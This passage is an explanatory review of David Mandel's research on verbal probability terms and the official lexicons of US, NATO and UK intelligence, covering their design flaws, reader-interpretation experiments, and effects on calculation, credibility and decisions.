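# David R. Mandel's research on probability words and the standard lexicons of intelligence agencies

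## What are the official probability lexicons, and what does Mandel find wrong with their design?

Intelligence analysts must judge matters they cannot know for certain, such as whether one country will attack another. They usually state their judgments with verbal probabilities, which are words or phrases such as "likely" or "remote chance". They could also give a numeric probability, either a single number (70%) or a range (60% to 90%). People attach different numbers to the same word, so several intelligence organizations have issued lexicons, which are official lists that put probability words in order and usually give each a numeric range. A lexicon should let the receiver, who reads or hears a judgment, understand a word as the sender intended it.

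David R. Mandel, a psychologist at the Toronto Research Centre of Defence Research and Development Canada, has studied for more than a decade how well these lexicons work. He led SAS-114, a NATO research group on how intelligence organizations assess and communicate uncertainty. His main co-authors on this subject are Daniel Irwin, Mandeep Dhami, David Budescu, Thomas Wallsten and Robert Collins. Their criticisms are their own and do not represent Canadian policy, as Mandel told the audience of his 2014 talk, *Experiences in Implementing Uncertainty Assessments in the Defense/Intelligence Communities*. He then turned to a passage by Sherman Kent, the CIA officer with whom the history of these lexicons begins.

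### Kent and the "serious possibility"

Kent helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which coordinated joint assessments for senior US officials. In March 1951 the office issued an estimate on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia. The drafters could not tell what the Kremlin would decide, but they wrote that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which was much higher than the chairman had thought.

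Kent then put the question to the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording. Their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%. Kent tells this story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, where he finds the disagreement within the Board perhaps more alarming than the misunderstanding with the State Department. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, so the members may have been approving sentences for months without agreeing on their meaning.

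With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent drew up a table of odds. They began with eleven phrases and attached a number to each, then gave this up for two reasons. Their evidence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions, and even where it was good enough, the words would not carry the precision to the reader. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five steps:

- "almost certain": 93%, give or take about 6 points
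- "probable": 75%, give or take about 12
- "chances about even": 50%, give or take about 10
- "probably not": 30%, give or take about 10
- "almost certainly not": 7%, give or take about 5

They kept "possible" off the scale. Kent wanted analysts to use it only for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it.

Some officers pasted the table to their office walls, while others laughed at it. The most serious resistance came from colleagues Kent called the "poets". They thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent also saw that analysts would never confine themselves to five phrases, and accepted synonyms such as "highly likely" for "almost certain" and "unlikely" for "probably not". He gave up on an agreed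 vocabulary and settled for persuading individuals. In its introduction to Kent's essay, the CIA acknowledged that the effort had not succeeded.

Official lexicons became common only after the faulty intelligence that preceded the 2003 war in Iraq. Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers*, trace the present policies on expressing uncertainty to that failure, and report that virtually every organization that adopted such a policy chose a lexicon. According to the National Intelligence University, the September 11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons led the US Congress to require, in a 2004 reform law, checks on whether analysts express uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the US directive on analytic standards, followed in 2007. The British scale may be older than the war, since Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability* (2023),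 a notice from the intelligence arm of the UK Ministry of Defence, places its origin in the early 2000s.

### The US, NATO and UK lexicons

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the US lexicon in *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current version of ICD 203. The lexicon has seven steps and two interchangeable sets of terms. NATO's lexicon, in the ratification draft of Edition B of *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, has five steps. The British lexicon, the Probability Yardstick, has seven, and its latest text is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

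| US (ODNI) | NATO | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | Highly unlikely: less than 10% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | (no separate term) | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 10–40% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | Even chance: 40–60% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% |
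| Likely / probable: 55–80% | Likely: 60–90% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| Very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | (no separate term) | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | Highly likely: more than 90% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% |

Mandel's papers cite the US directive of 2015 and the NATO doctrine of 2016. The US ranges are still in force, and ODNI has since made only technical amendments to the directive, on an ombuds office and annual training. US analysts must use the directive's terms, and ODNI strongly encourages them to keep to one set of terms. A report that mixes "likely" with "probable" needs a disclaimer that the two mean the same.

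A commercial catalogue of standards lists the June 2016 edition of NATO's doctrine as inactive. Two later editions, from November 2021 and May 2022, are restricted, so the public cannot see whether the ranges have changed. Criticism of NATO's numbers is therefore certain to apply only to the older doctrine.

In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) maintains the yardstick. The post dates from 2005 and is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which says the profession has more than 1,700 analysts across government. PHIA expects them to use the yardstick, and to state and explain the meaning of any other probability wording they use.

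All three organizations also ask analysts to rate their confidence in a judgment as low, moderate or high. This rating describes the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment and is separate from the probability of the event. An analyst might have high confidence that an attack is unlikely because many good sources point that way, or low confidence in the same judgment because it depends on a single informant. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them. NATO bases confidence mainly on the quality of the information and on whether several means of collection support it, while the British method also considers how complex and volatile the situation is.

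### What Mandel objects to

Mandel set out the main objections to the design of these lists in a 2019 paper for a NATO conference, and Irwin and Mandel reviewed agency standards again in 2020. One objection is that the lists disagree with one another. NATO's "even chance" runs from 40% to 60%, twice as wide as the US "roughly even chance" (45% to 55%), so it also covers the top of the US "unlikely" range (40% to 45%) and the bottom of "likely" (55% to 60%).

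Other terms in the table conflict more sharply. A British analyst who writes "highly unlikely" means about 10% to 20%, but a reader who applies the NATO list will take it to mean less than 10%. "Highly likely" means about 80% to 90% in Britain and more than 90% in NATO. The ranges meet at 10% and 90% but do not overlap. Britain and the United States are both members of NATO, so an officer may have to work with two lexicons in the same week. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), which Mandel wrote with Emily Ho, Budescu and Dhami, had described the general problem of organizations writing separate lexicons that give the same terms different meanings. A single list would solve this if all the allies could agree on one.

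Neighboring ranges also share endpoints. In the US list, 20% is both the top of "very unlikely" and the bottom of "unlikely", so an analyst who settles on 20% may choose either term. The same happens at 5%, 45%, 55%, 80% and 95%. People tend to pick round numbers like these, and six of the nineteen multiples of five between 5% and 95% fall on a shared boundary. NATO's list has the problem only at 40% and 60%. ODNI offers no reason for the overlap in the US list, a drafting fault that is simple to fix. "Unlikely" could run from 20% up to, but not including, 45%, much as NATO already separates "less than 10%" from "10% to 40%".

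The British list has the opposite defect. Its ranges do not touch, and Mandel points to gaps such as the one between 5% and 10%. An analyst who puts the chance of a coup at 7% has no word for it and must either round the estimate or leave the yardstick. There are six such gaps of about five points each, which together leave some 30% of the scale without a term. One of them starts at 50%. "Realistic possibility" stops just short of it and "likely" begins at about 55%, so the yardstick has no word for the odds of a coin toss. ("Realistic possibility" is also exactly the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to ban, a "possibility" with an adjective to strengthen it.)

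Defence Intelligence said it left gaps between the ranges on the British scale "to avoid a false impression of accuracy." This is partly reasonable, since a sharp line at 20% would suggest that analysts can tell 19% from 21%, and usually they cannot. Kent's table also had gaps, for instance between 12% and 20%. But the gaps make each British range narrower. If the UK government closed them by moving each limit to the middle of the gap, "highly unlikely" would stretch from about 7.5% to 22.5%, a less precise claim than the present 10% to 20%. The word "about" before most of the limits already signals that they are not exact, and would do so equally well on a continuous scale.

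Another objection is that the lexicon does not distinguish between rare events and far rarer ones at the ends of the scale. The US ranges stop at 1% and 99%, so an event with a probability of one in a million strictly falls outside them. In practice an analyst will call it "remote", the same word used for a probability of one in a hundred. The difference matters when the event would be a disaster. If an attack would kill a million people, a 1% chance of it means 10,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means one. ODNI gives no reason for the limits. Elsewhere in the same directive, it tells analysts to take particular care over alternatives "when low probability events could produce high-impact results", although its vocabulary is least informative in those cases.

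Extending the US scale to 0% and 100% would fill the gaps at its ends, but it would not separate the two events. The British "remote chance", which begins just above zero, covers both of them, as does NATO's "highly unlikely", which covers everything up to 10%. Adding steps at the bottom, such as one for anything below one in a thousand, would help, but the lowest step would always group together events whose probabilities differ by large factors.

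The same limitation affects the middle of the scale, where redrawing the boundaries also only moves the problem. NATO's "likely" covers 60% to 90%, or odds from 3 to 2 up to 9 to 1. An analyst whose estimate rises from 62% to 88% will therefore report the same word, while one whose estimate rises from 59% to 61% must change words. Sorting estimates into a few categories also measurably reduces accuracy. Narrower ranges would reduce the loss, but they require more terms, and Kent gave up on a set of eleven.

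The UK government answers part of this criticism by arguing that most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. It also says the yardstick makes analysts commit themselves, because they can no longer write that something "might" happen and leave the reader to guess the odds. That is an improvement on the practice of 1951, despite Mandel's objections to the boundaries. The improvement is smaller where official documents use probability words outside the lexicon. In the same chapter as its five-step list, NATO has analysts grade the credibility of a piece of information as "probably true", "possibly true", "doubtful" or "improbable", without giving any of these terms a number.

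Researchers have proposed lists with better ranges, based on how people already use the words. But even a single shared list with no gaps or overlaps would work only if readers understood the words as the list defines them. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) conclude from experimental data that the agencies' current methods do not achieve this.

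## Do readers understand the words as the lexicons define them?

Researchers test a lexicon by showing people a sentence that contains one of its terms, asking what probability the writer had in mind, and comparing the answers with the official range. The first tests of this kind used climate reports, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has a lexicon much like those of the intelligence agencies.

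### Climate reports and the US lexicon

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the words. A second also saw the IPCC's table of terms and ranges, and could reopen it at any time. A third saw the official range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

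The table helped very little. Budescu and colleagues counted an answer as consistent if both its bounds fell inside the official range. With the table, 13.5% of answers for the four main terms were consistent, compared with 6.1% without it. For "very likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 90%, the figures were 6.0% and 3.1%. Readers took high probabilities to be lower than the authors meant and low ones to be higher. The combined format, with the range next to the word, brought their estimates closer to the official ranges.

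Some of the misreading may come from how the sentences were worded. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the IPCC's sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" so that they had three for each term, and several sentences in the set are double negatives. In one, it is very unlikely that heat waves will *not* become more frequent. In *Never Say “Not”*, Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) re-analyzed the data and found that negative wording made the readings worse.

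Larger studies had similar results, though. Budescu and other colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and found an average overlap with the official ranges of 18.5% for readers who had the table and 33.6% for those who saw the combined format. In a summary for an IPCC meeting in Oslo, Budescu (2016) reported that readers in every sample read the statements as much closer to 50% than the authors intended.

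Mandel, Wallsten and Budescu (2021) opposed a lexicon that climate scientists had proposed for studies linking extreme weather to climate change. In *Numerically Bounded Linguistic Probability Schemes Are Unlikely to Communicate Uncertainty Effectively*, they argued that behavioral research shows such lexicons are ineffective. They wrote that an organization that wants one anyway should fit its ranges to how users already understand the words, as *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* had proposed.

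Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, applied the test to intelligence reports and ICD 203. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, to read eight statements from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group had no help with the words. The other groups had a link to the full table, a pop-up that showed the range when they pointed at the word, or the combined format.

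Average overlap was 32% with no help, 39% with the link, 40% with the pop-up and 66% with the combined format. Fewer than half the people who had the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for only two of the eight statements on average. Their overlap was still only 44%. The link is the closest of the four formats to what agencies do now, since a policymaker who reads "likely" in a report must look elsewhere for its range.

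### Two ways to score overlap

Mandel and Irwin were concerned that defenders of the present system could dismiss these figures because of the way Wintle and colleagues had calculated overlap. Suppose a reader takes a word to mean anything from *a* to *b*, and the lexicon defines it as *A* to *B*. The formula that Wintle and colleagues used was:

overlap = 100 × [min(*b*, *B*) − max(*a*, *A*)] ÷ [max(*b*, *B*) − min(*a*, *A*)]

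This divides the stretch that the two ranges share by the whole stretch that they cover between them. Mandel and Irwin replaced it with:

overlap = 100 × (1 − [max(*b* − *B*, 0) + max(*A* − *a*, 0)] ÷ [*b* − *a*])

Wherever the ranges overlap, this is the share of the reader's own range that lies inside the official one. (The published version has *a* − *A* where this one has *A* − *a*. That must be a misprint, because it would take points from the answers the authors wanted to credit.)

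A reader might think that NATO's "even chance", officially 40% to 60%, means 45% to 55%. The two ranges share 10 points and together cover 20, so the first formula gives 50%. The reader's whole range falls inside NATO's, so the second gives 100%. Mandel and Irwin consider the second score fairer because an analyst who uses a term claims only that the probability lies somewhere in its range, and because people generally value precise information.

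The first formula also has merit, and Mandel and Irwin do not call it wrong. A reader who knows only that an analyst wrote "likely" has no grounds for narrowing the US range of 55% to 80% to, say, 60% to 65%, yet under the second formula that narrower range scores 100%. The second formula would divide by zero if a reader's range had no width, so Mandel and Irwin scored such answers as 100% if they fell inside the official range and 0% if they fell outside. Two readers who took "likely" to mean exactly 56% and exactly 79% would therefore both agree perfectly with the lexicon, despite differing from each other by 23 percentage points.

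In practice, the choice of formula changes the scores much more than the ranking. The last column below does not depend on this choice, because it counts only whether a reader's best estimate fell inside the official range.

| Format | Overlap, first formula | Overlap, second formula | Best estimate in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 60% |
| Link to table | 39% | 60% | 67% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 60% | 68% |
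| Word and range | 66% | 82% | 83% |

The last two columns come from the re-analysis, which also left out 190 answers whose lowest value was above their highest. Wintle and colleagues had kept these answers and reordered the values. On each of the three measures, readers do at most about nine points better with access to the table than without help.

### Mandel and Irwin's experiment

None of these studies included a group that saw numbers without words, so they could not show whether the word in the combined format helped. Mandel and Irwin (2021) included one in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. Through an online panel, they recruited 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States whose first language was English. All participants first saw the NATO lexicon, then read a description of a humanitarian crisis that threatened 1,000 displaced civilians, along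 with a senior intelligence analyst's forecast.

People read a forecast that half of these civilians would survive, or that half would die, in one of three formats. Some read that this was "likely" or "unlikely", others read the same word followed by NATO's range, and the rest read only the range, which was a 60% to 90% chance or a 10% to 40% chance. The forecast stayed on the screen while they moved sliders to give their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability the analyst had in mind. They could reopen the lexicon once before the questions began, but could not see it while answering.

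Mandel and Irwin used three measures of agreement: the second overlap formula, whether the best estimate fell inside NATO's range, and how far it lay from the middle of that range.

| Measure | Word only | Word and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with NATO's range | 39.8% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| Best estimate in NATO's range | 39.9% | 69.0% | 69.2% |
| Average distance from middle of range | 20.6 points | 14.1 points | 15.0 points |

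The word alone did much worse than the other two formats on every measure, and those two did not differ significantly from each other. A distance of 20.6 points is very poor, because someone who ignored the word and always answered 50% would have been off by only 25 points, given that the middle of "likely" is 75% and the middle of "unlikely" is 25%.

Half the people in the word-only group had seen a version of the lexicon that listed the five terms in order without any numbers. The other half had read the numerical ranges moments before, but this did surprisingly little to fix what the words meant to them. Overlap was 40% for those who had seen the ranges and 33% for those who had not, and the two measures based on best estimates showed no significant effect.

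Just over half the participants who had seen the full table chose to reopen it. In the word-only group, those who reopened it agreed with NATO's ranges more than those who didn't, but less than people who had the numbers in the sentence. Because participants chose whether to look, those who did may have agreed more partly because they were more careful.

### The answers of 50%

The median reader put both "unlikely" and "likely" at or very near 50%. Much of this came from people who answered between 49% and 51%. They made up 37.2% of those who saw only the word, 9.0% of those who saw the word and the range, and 5.8% of those who saw only the range. These participants also gave narrower ranges than everyone else, which counts against the explanation Mandel and Irwin first considered, that they answered 50% because they did not know. Earlier researchers had found that people often say "fifty-fifty"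 in that sense, but people who do not know should give wide ranges.

In the word-only group, 11.0% of participants answered 50% for all three estimates (best, lowest and highest), give or take a point or two on the slider. Only one person (0.3%) did so in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suggest that about a tenth of people find it hard to turn a probability word into even an approximate number. They call this "representational mapping incapacity" and found no sign that it was linked to poor numeracy.

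A simpler explanation is that some readers took the 50% from the forecast itself, which was about "half of these civilians". Someone who read quickly or misunderstood the question may have done this, and would then have had no reason to give a range. The phrase appeared in all three formats, but it could still have caused the difference between them, because "half" was the only quantity in the word-only forecast, while the other readers also saw NATO's percentages. Mandel and Irwin do not discuss this possibility. They suggest instead that the midpoint attracts people as a natural default, and note that their sliders started at 0, which should if anything have drawn people away from 50%.

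Evidence from the other studies is mixed. Wintle and colleagues' readers gave "unlikely" an average of 29% and "likely" 73%, so people can tell the words apart. In an earlier survey of the US public on IPCC sentences, however, Budescu and colleagues found averages of 44% and 54%, although the question did not contain the word "half". The wording probably enlarged the cluster but was not the only cause of readings near the middle. Repeating the experiment with "a quarter of these civilians" would show how much the wording mattered, because some of the answers should then move to 25%.

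The main result, lower agreement with the word-only format, held when Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who had answered about 50%, though the margin was smaller. The exclusion should have favored the word-only group, which lost over a third of its members. The claim that readers cannot tell "likely" from "unlikely" is weaker. Without those people, the median for each word fell inside NATO's range, and the words no longer separated low from high probabilities significantly worse than the numbers did.

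### What readers do with a range on the page

People who saw "60% to 90%" in the forecast could copy it into their answers, and the experiment cannot distinguish copying from understanding. Mandel and Irwin do not raise this as a problem. It may not be one for their purpose, since a reader who copies the range still reports what the sender meant, and most of the word-only group did not. Many answers were also not copied, since about 31% of best estimates in both formats with numbers fell outside the range shown. But the high agreement does not show that people grasp what a 60% to 90% chance implies, or that they would make better decisions with it.

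Mandel and Irwin warn in their re-analysis that a reader who sees the combined format, such as "likely [55–80%]", may take the range as the analyst's own estimate for this event, when it is only the lexicon's definition of "likely". If the analyst put the chance at 75% to 85%, a reader who copied 55% to 80% would score perfectly and still have the wrong idea of what the analyst thought.

Adding a word to the number might also do harm. Mandel and Irwin cite a study in which people overestimated the risk of a cancer treatment's side effects far more when they read a word such as "common" with the number than when they read the number alone. Mandel and Irwin's own experiment found neither harm nor benefit from adding the word.

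Mandel and Irwin also tested members of the public, not ministers, generals or other officials, yet they draw conclusions for intelligence organizations from this sample. Participants with better numeracy, stronger verbal reasoning and more open-minded thinking agreed more closely with NATO's ranges, although the correlations were weak (between 0.13 and 0.24). Officials may well score higher on all three, and they see the terms more often.

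### Intelligence analysts

Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, and the first included 41 intelligence analysts. Participants gave best estimates of "likely" and "unlikely" and, separated by other tasks, lower and upper bounds. Over half of the non-experts and about a quarter of the analysts gave inconsistent answers, such as a best estimate outside their own bounds. The analysts were more consistent, but their figure is rough because it represents only about ten people.

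The same participants mixed up probability with analytic confidence. Low confidence in an estimate of 70% should widen the range around 70% without moving its center. Irwin and Mandel found that the stated confidence level shifted people's estimates more than it widened the ranges around them, and that both analysts and non-experts made this mistake. ODNI's rule against putting probability and confidence in one sentence is meant to prevent this confusion.

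Most non-experts preferred numbers to words, while the analysts split about evenly. Yet most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative, so some of the analysts who preferred words must have had a reason other than informativeness.

Analysts also write the reports, and Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, studied the words they choose when they aren't given a list. She showed 26 analysts from one UK organization eleven circles and asked them to describe in words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on the black sector of each. The sector covered from 0% to 100% of the circle, in steps of ten points. Together the analysts used 145 different phrases, not counting close variants. An earlier study of 119 CIA analysts had collected 170.

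Half of Dhami's analysts used "likely", and they applied it to chances from 60% to 80%. The 58% who used "unlikely" applied it to chances from 10% to 40%, a wider range than the 15% to 20% in UK Defence Intelligence's definition at the time. Analysts used "possible" for chances from 10% to 60%, which supports Kent's decision to keep it off his scale.

Five of the fourteen terms in the US lexicon went unused, as did "realistic possibility", which then covered a quarter of the British scale. Dhami takes this as evidence that the lists contain words analysts do not naturally use. That is convincing for "realistic possibility", since several circles fell within its range, but less so for "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) and "nearly certain" (95% to 99%), since no circle had a black sector that small or that large. "Roughly even chance" would also have been an odd description of a circle that was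 exactly half black. Dhami acknowledges that the comparison is limited, and her task measured which words analysts use by habit, not whether they follow rules. An analyst who says "slim" in this task may still write "highly unlikely" in a report when the rules require it.

### Context

A lexicon gives each word one range for every subject, but readers adjust the meaning to the event. In their 2022 review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel report eye-tracking evidence that people look longer at the surrounding information when a probability is given in words than when it is given as a number. Patients take the same terms to mean a greater risk than clinicians do. Training may not prevent this. Wintle and colleagues cite research finding that weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, still vary their interpretations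 with context as much as other people do.

In the climate studies, readers' interpretations of the IPCC's sentences also varied with their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no link between participants' politics and their best estimates for the intelligence statements, though they asked only how liberal or conservative participants were, not what they thought about foreign policy.

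The effect most relevant to intelligence appeared in a 2015 study by Mandel, in which probability words described an operation's success or failure. When the words described failure, people gave higher numbers to the low terms and lower numbers to the high ones, which made the terms harder to tell apart. Dhami and Mandel later found something similar with a forensic report on whether a defendant was fit to plead. If this holds generally, probability words convey less about a possible failure than about a possible success.

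The 2021 experiment was partly an attempt to reproduce the effect, so some participants read about civilians surviving and others about civilians dying. Mandel and Irwin expected the first group to separate "likely" from "unlikely" more clearly, but found no difference. They suggest this is because the earlier studies compared two different events, whereas half the civilians surviving and half of them dying is one event described in two ways. They also accept that the effect may not be robust. The cluster at 50% is another possible reason, because the medians for the two words were already close together and a less favorable description could bring them little closer.

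## What else changes when a probability is given in words?

Even if every reader understood "likely" exactly as the US lexicon defines it, as anything from 55% to 80%, stating a probability in words would still have other effects. This is because people also combine it with other probabilities, take it as advice, act on it, and later check whether it was right.

### Combining probabilities

A coup might depend on four independent conditions, meaning that none of them makes another more or less probable. An analyst calls each one "likely", which means 55% to 80% in the US lexicon. The chance that all four hold is the product of their probabilities, which is between about 9% (0.55⁴) and 41% (0.80⁴). In the same lexicon, the coup is therefore "unlikely" or "very unlikely", but a reader who has seen "likely" four times may expect it to happen. Each condition would need a probability above 84%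 to make the coup more likely than not. With NATO's wider range for "likely" (60% to 90%), the chance that all four hold is between 13% and 66%.

In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) tested how well people average and multiply sets of four probabilities. In four experiments, with 213, 201, 26 and 343 participants, some people received the probabilities as words and others as single numbers such as 0.75. Those who received numbers gave more accurate and more logically coherent answers. For example, the product of four probabilities can never exceed the smallest of them, so a larger answer is incoherent whatever the words mean. Numbers had this advantage for both intelligence analysts and non-experts, even after accounting for calculator use.

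In the fourth experiment, participants given numeric ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 did no better than those given words. People given single numbers tended to work out the answer in their heads instead of guessing, which explained part of their advantage over people given words. Ranges may discourage mental calculation because four ranges contain eight numbers, and a full answer takes one calculation for the low ends and another for the high ends.

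This result counts against the combined format, "likely (60% to 90%)", which did very well in the experiments on agreement. Most ranges in the lexicons are wider than 0.70 to 0.80, so they are unlikely to help people multiply probabilities. An agency could avoid the problem by having analysts do the calculation and report only the result, but the analysts would need a single number for each condition, and they often have to get these numbers from other people's reports.

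### Implied advice

Probability phrases have a directionality, meaning that they draw attention to an event either happening or not happening. "Some chance" is positive, while "doubtful" and "unlikely" are negative, though all three convey a low probability. A host will probably set a place for a guest who says there is "some chance" of coming to dinner, but may not for one who says it is "doubtful." A negative phrase can also convey a high probability, as "not entirely certain" does. Numeric probabilities are usually positive or ambiguous, even when low.

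Directionality also affects how people combine forecasts. Teigen (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, found that two positive phrases lead people to a higher combined estimate and two negative phrases to a lower one, regardless of the probabilities the phrases convey. Numbers had a similar but weaker effect.

The lexicons order their terms by probability alone. On the British yardstick, an estimate that rises from 35% to 40% moves from "unlikely", which is negative, to "realistic possibility", which sounds positive. A reader could take this small change for a reversal of the analyst's view.

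A positive phrase may have misled President Kennedy in 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that a plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) recounts that the officer who wrote this meant it as a warning and that the Chiefs put the odds at about three in ten. Kennedy came to believe that they had endorsed the plan. The phrase was vague about the odds, and it also directed attention to success.

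Implied advice can also affect a forecaster's reputation. In studies from 2017 and 2018, Jenkins, Harris and Lark looked at forecasters who had given a low probability to an event that then happened. These forecasters kept more credibility if they had used a number (20%) or a range (10% to 30%) than if they had written "unlikely". Mandel cited the studies in a 2019 book chapter as a reason to doubt that words protect intelligence agencies from blame better than numbers do.

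But Jenkins, Harris and Lark had tested only forecasts that turned out wrong. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, saw two possible explanations for the result. People might prefer numbers, in which case numbers should help forecasters whatever they predict and whatever happens. Or people might judge forecasters by the advice a forecast seems to give. Saying a stock is "unlikely" to rise sounds like advice not to buy, which looks bad if the stock rises and good if it falls. "A 20% chance" gives less clear advice, so the forecaster should get less blame if the stock rises and less credit if it falls. The format should not matter for high probabilities, because "likely" and "a 70% chance" both sound like advice to buy.

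Collins and Mandel asked 258 Canadian and American adults to imagine consulting a financial adviser. The adviser said that a company's stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially over the next year, or that it had about a 20% or 70% chance of doing so. Participants read that they had followed the forecast, investing if the probability was high and not investing if it was low, and then learned what the stock had done. They rated the forecast's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and their future trust in the adviser. Collins and Mandel combined these ratings into a credibility score. A second experiment repeated this with 601 people and chances of 25% and 75%.

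The table shows how far apart the two formats were, in standard deviations of the credibility score.

| Forecast | Outcome | More credible format | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Stock rose (forecast wrong) | Number | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Low | Stock fell (forecast right) | Word | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| High | Rose or fell | No significant difference | – | – |

These results fit the explanation based on implied advice, and they qualify Mandel's earlier claim that using numbers protects forecasters from blame. Using numbers helped an adviser's credibility only when an event the adviser had called improbable happened, and hurt it when the event did not happen. The second outcome is much more common, because if an adviser's 25% forecasts are sound, three out of four of the events will not happen. When the two outcomes are weighted by how often they occur, both experiments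 suggest that words are better for an adviser's average credibility.

An intelligence agency may still worry more about the fourth event, because an attack that analysts called unlikely is much more likely to lead to an inquiry than a predicted attack that never came. Dhami and Mandel list saving face as one use of probability words, but words did not do significantly better than numbers after a wrong forecast in either experiment.

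In the second experiment, participants also rated the forecast before they learned the outcome. When the forecast was low, those who read "unlikely" found the advice clearer than the probability, while those who read "25% chance" found the opposite. Collins and Mandel consider such hidden advice a fault in intelligence reports, because analysts are supposed to inform policy without taking sides. They want analysts to give any advice openly, with reasons, and separately from the forecast.

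They also report that the adviser's accuracy, measured as the distance between forecast and outcome, was unrelated to credibility after they controlled for how clear the advice was and whether it proved right. This is a weak test for the numeric forecasts, which were either 25% or 75%. The distance could only be 25 or 75 points, so it depended only on whether the adviser had been right or wrong.

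A rival explanation is that readers took "unlikely" to mean much less than 25%. The word would then have been a stronger forecast than the number, earning more credit when right and more blame when wrong. Collins and Mandel reject this explanation because participants translated "unlikely" as 48% on average. That is close to the answers of 50% in Mandel and Irwin's later experiment, although the stock forecast did not contain the word "half". But the translations had a standard deviation of 27 points, and some participants may have given the chance that the stock would *not* rise. If so, the true average was lower than 48%, and the rival explanation is harder to dismiss.

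Only the numeric forecasts contained the word "chance", and one reviewer thought that word was positive in itself. Collins and Mandel disagree, and suggest testing how people understand "an unlikely chance".

### Decisions

In those experiments, participants read a story in which their decision had already been made. In four further experiments, published in 2024, Collins and Mandel, with MacLeod, had 201, 439, 435 and 696 participants draw their own conclusions from a financial expert's forecast and make a decision. Participants interpreted words more pessimistically than the equivalent numbers when the probability was low, but words and numbers had the same positive direction when it was high.

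Participants inferred a recommendation that matched the direction of the forecast, and a statistical analysis indicated that the format affected their decisions through this inference. The analysis cannot fully establish that the inference influenced the decisions, since someone already inclined to invest may also read a forecast as encouragement. But the assigned format did change what people decided, whether or not it did so through the inference.

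This matters most when a low probability justifies action. If $100 has a 25% chance of becoming $500 and is otherwise lost, the average return is $125, so an investor who can afford the risk has reason to take it. An investor who reads that success is "unlikely" may stay out without considering the size of the gain. A 25% chance of an attack may likewise justify putting troops on alert, while "an attack is unlikely" may sound like advice against doing so. However, these experiments used financial forecasts, and Collins and Mandel had already called for tests with losses and threats to life. Numbers may have a different effect there, since Friedman reports that explicit probabilities make officials more cautious about risking lives and resources.

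In *Verbal and Numeric Eyewitness Confidence Differentially Affect Decision-Making*, Pennekamp (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to convict when they received an eyewitness's confidence in words rather than numbers. Pennekamp suggests that because words are ambiguous, jurors could interpret them to fit the witness's identification.

### Accuracy

A lexicon also removes information before anyone reads the report, because analysts must fit their estimates into a few categories. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured this loss with 888,328 numeric forecasts from tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In the tournaments, 1,832 people answered 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. Friedman and colleagues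 replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and calculated how much worse the forecasts scored.

They used the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given a probability *p* happen in a share *p* of cases. If the reader receives *q* instead, the expected score is:

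*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

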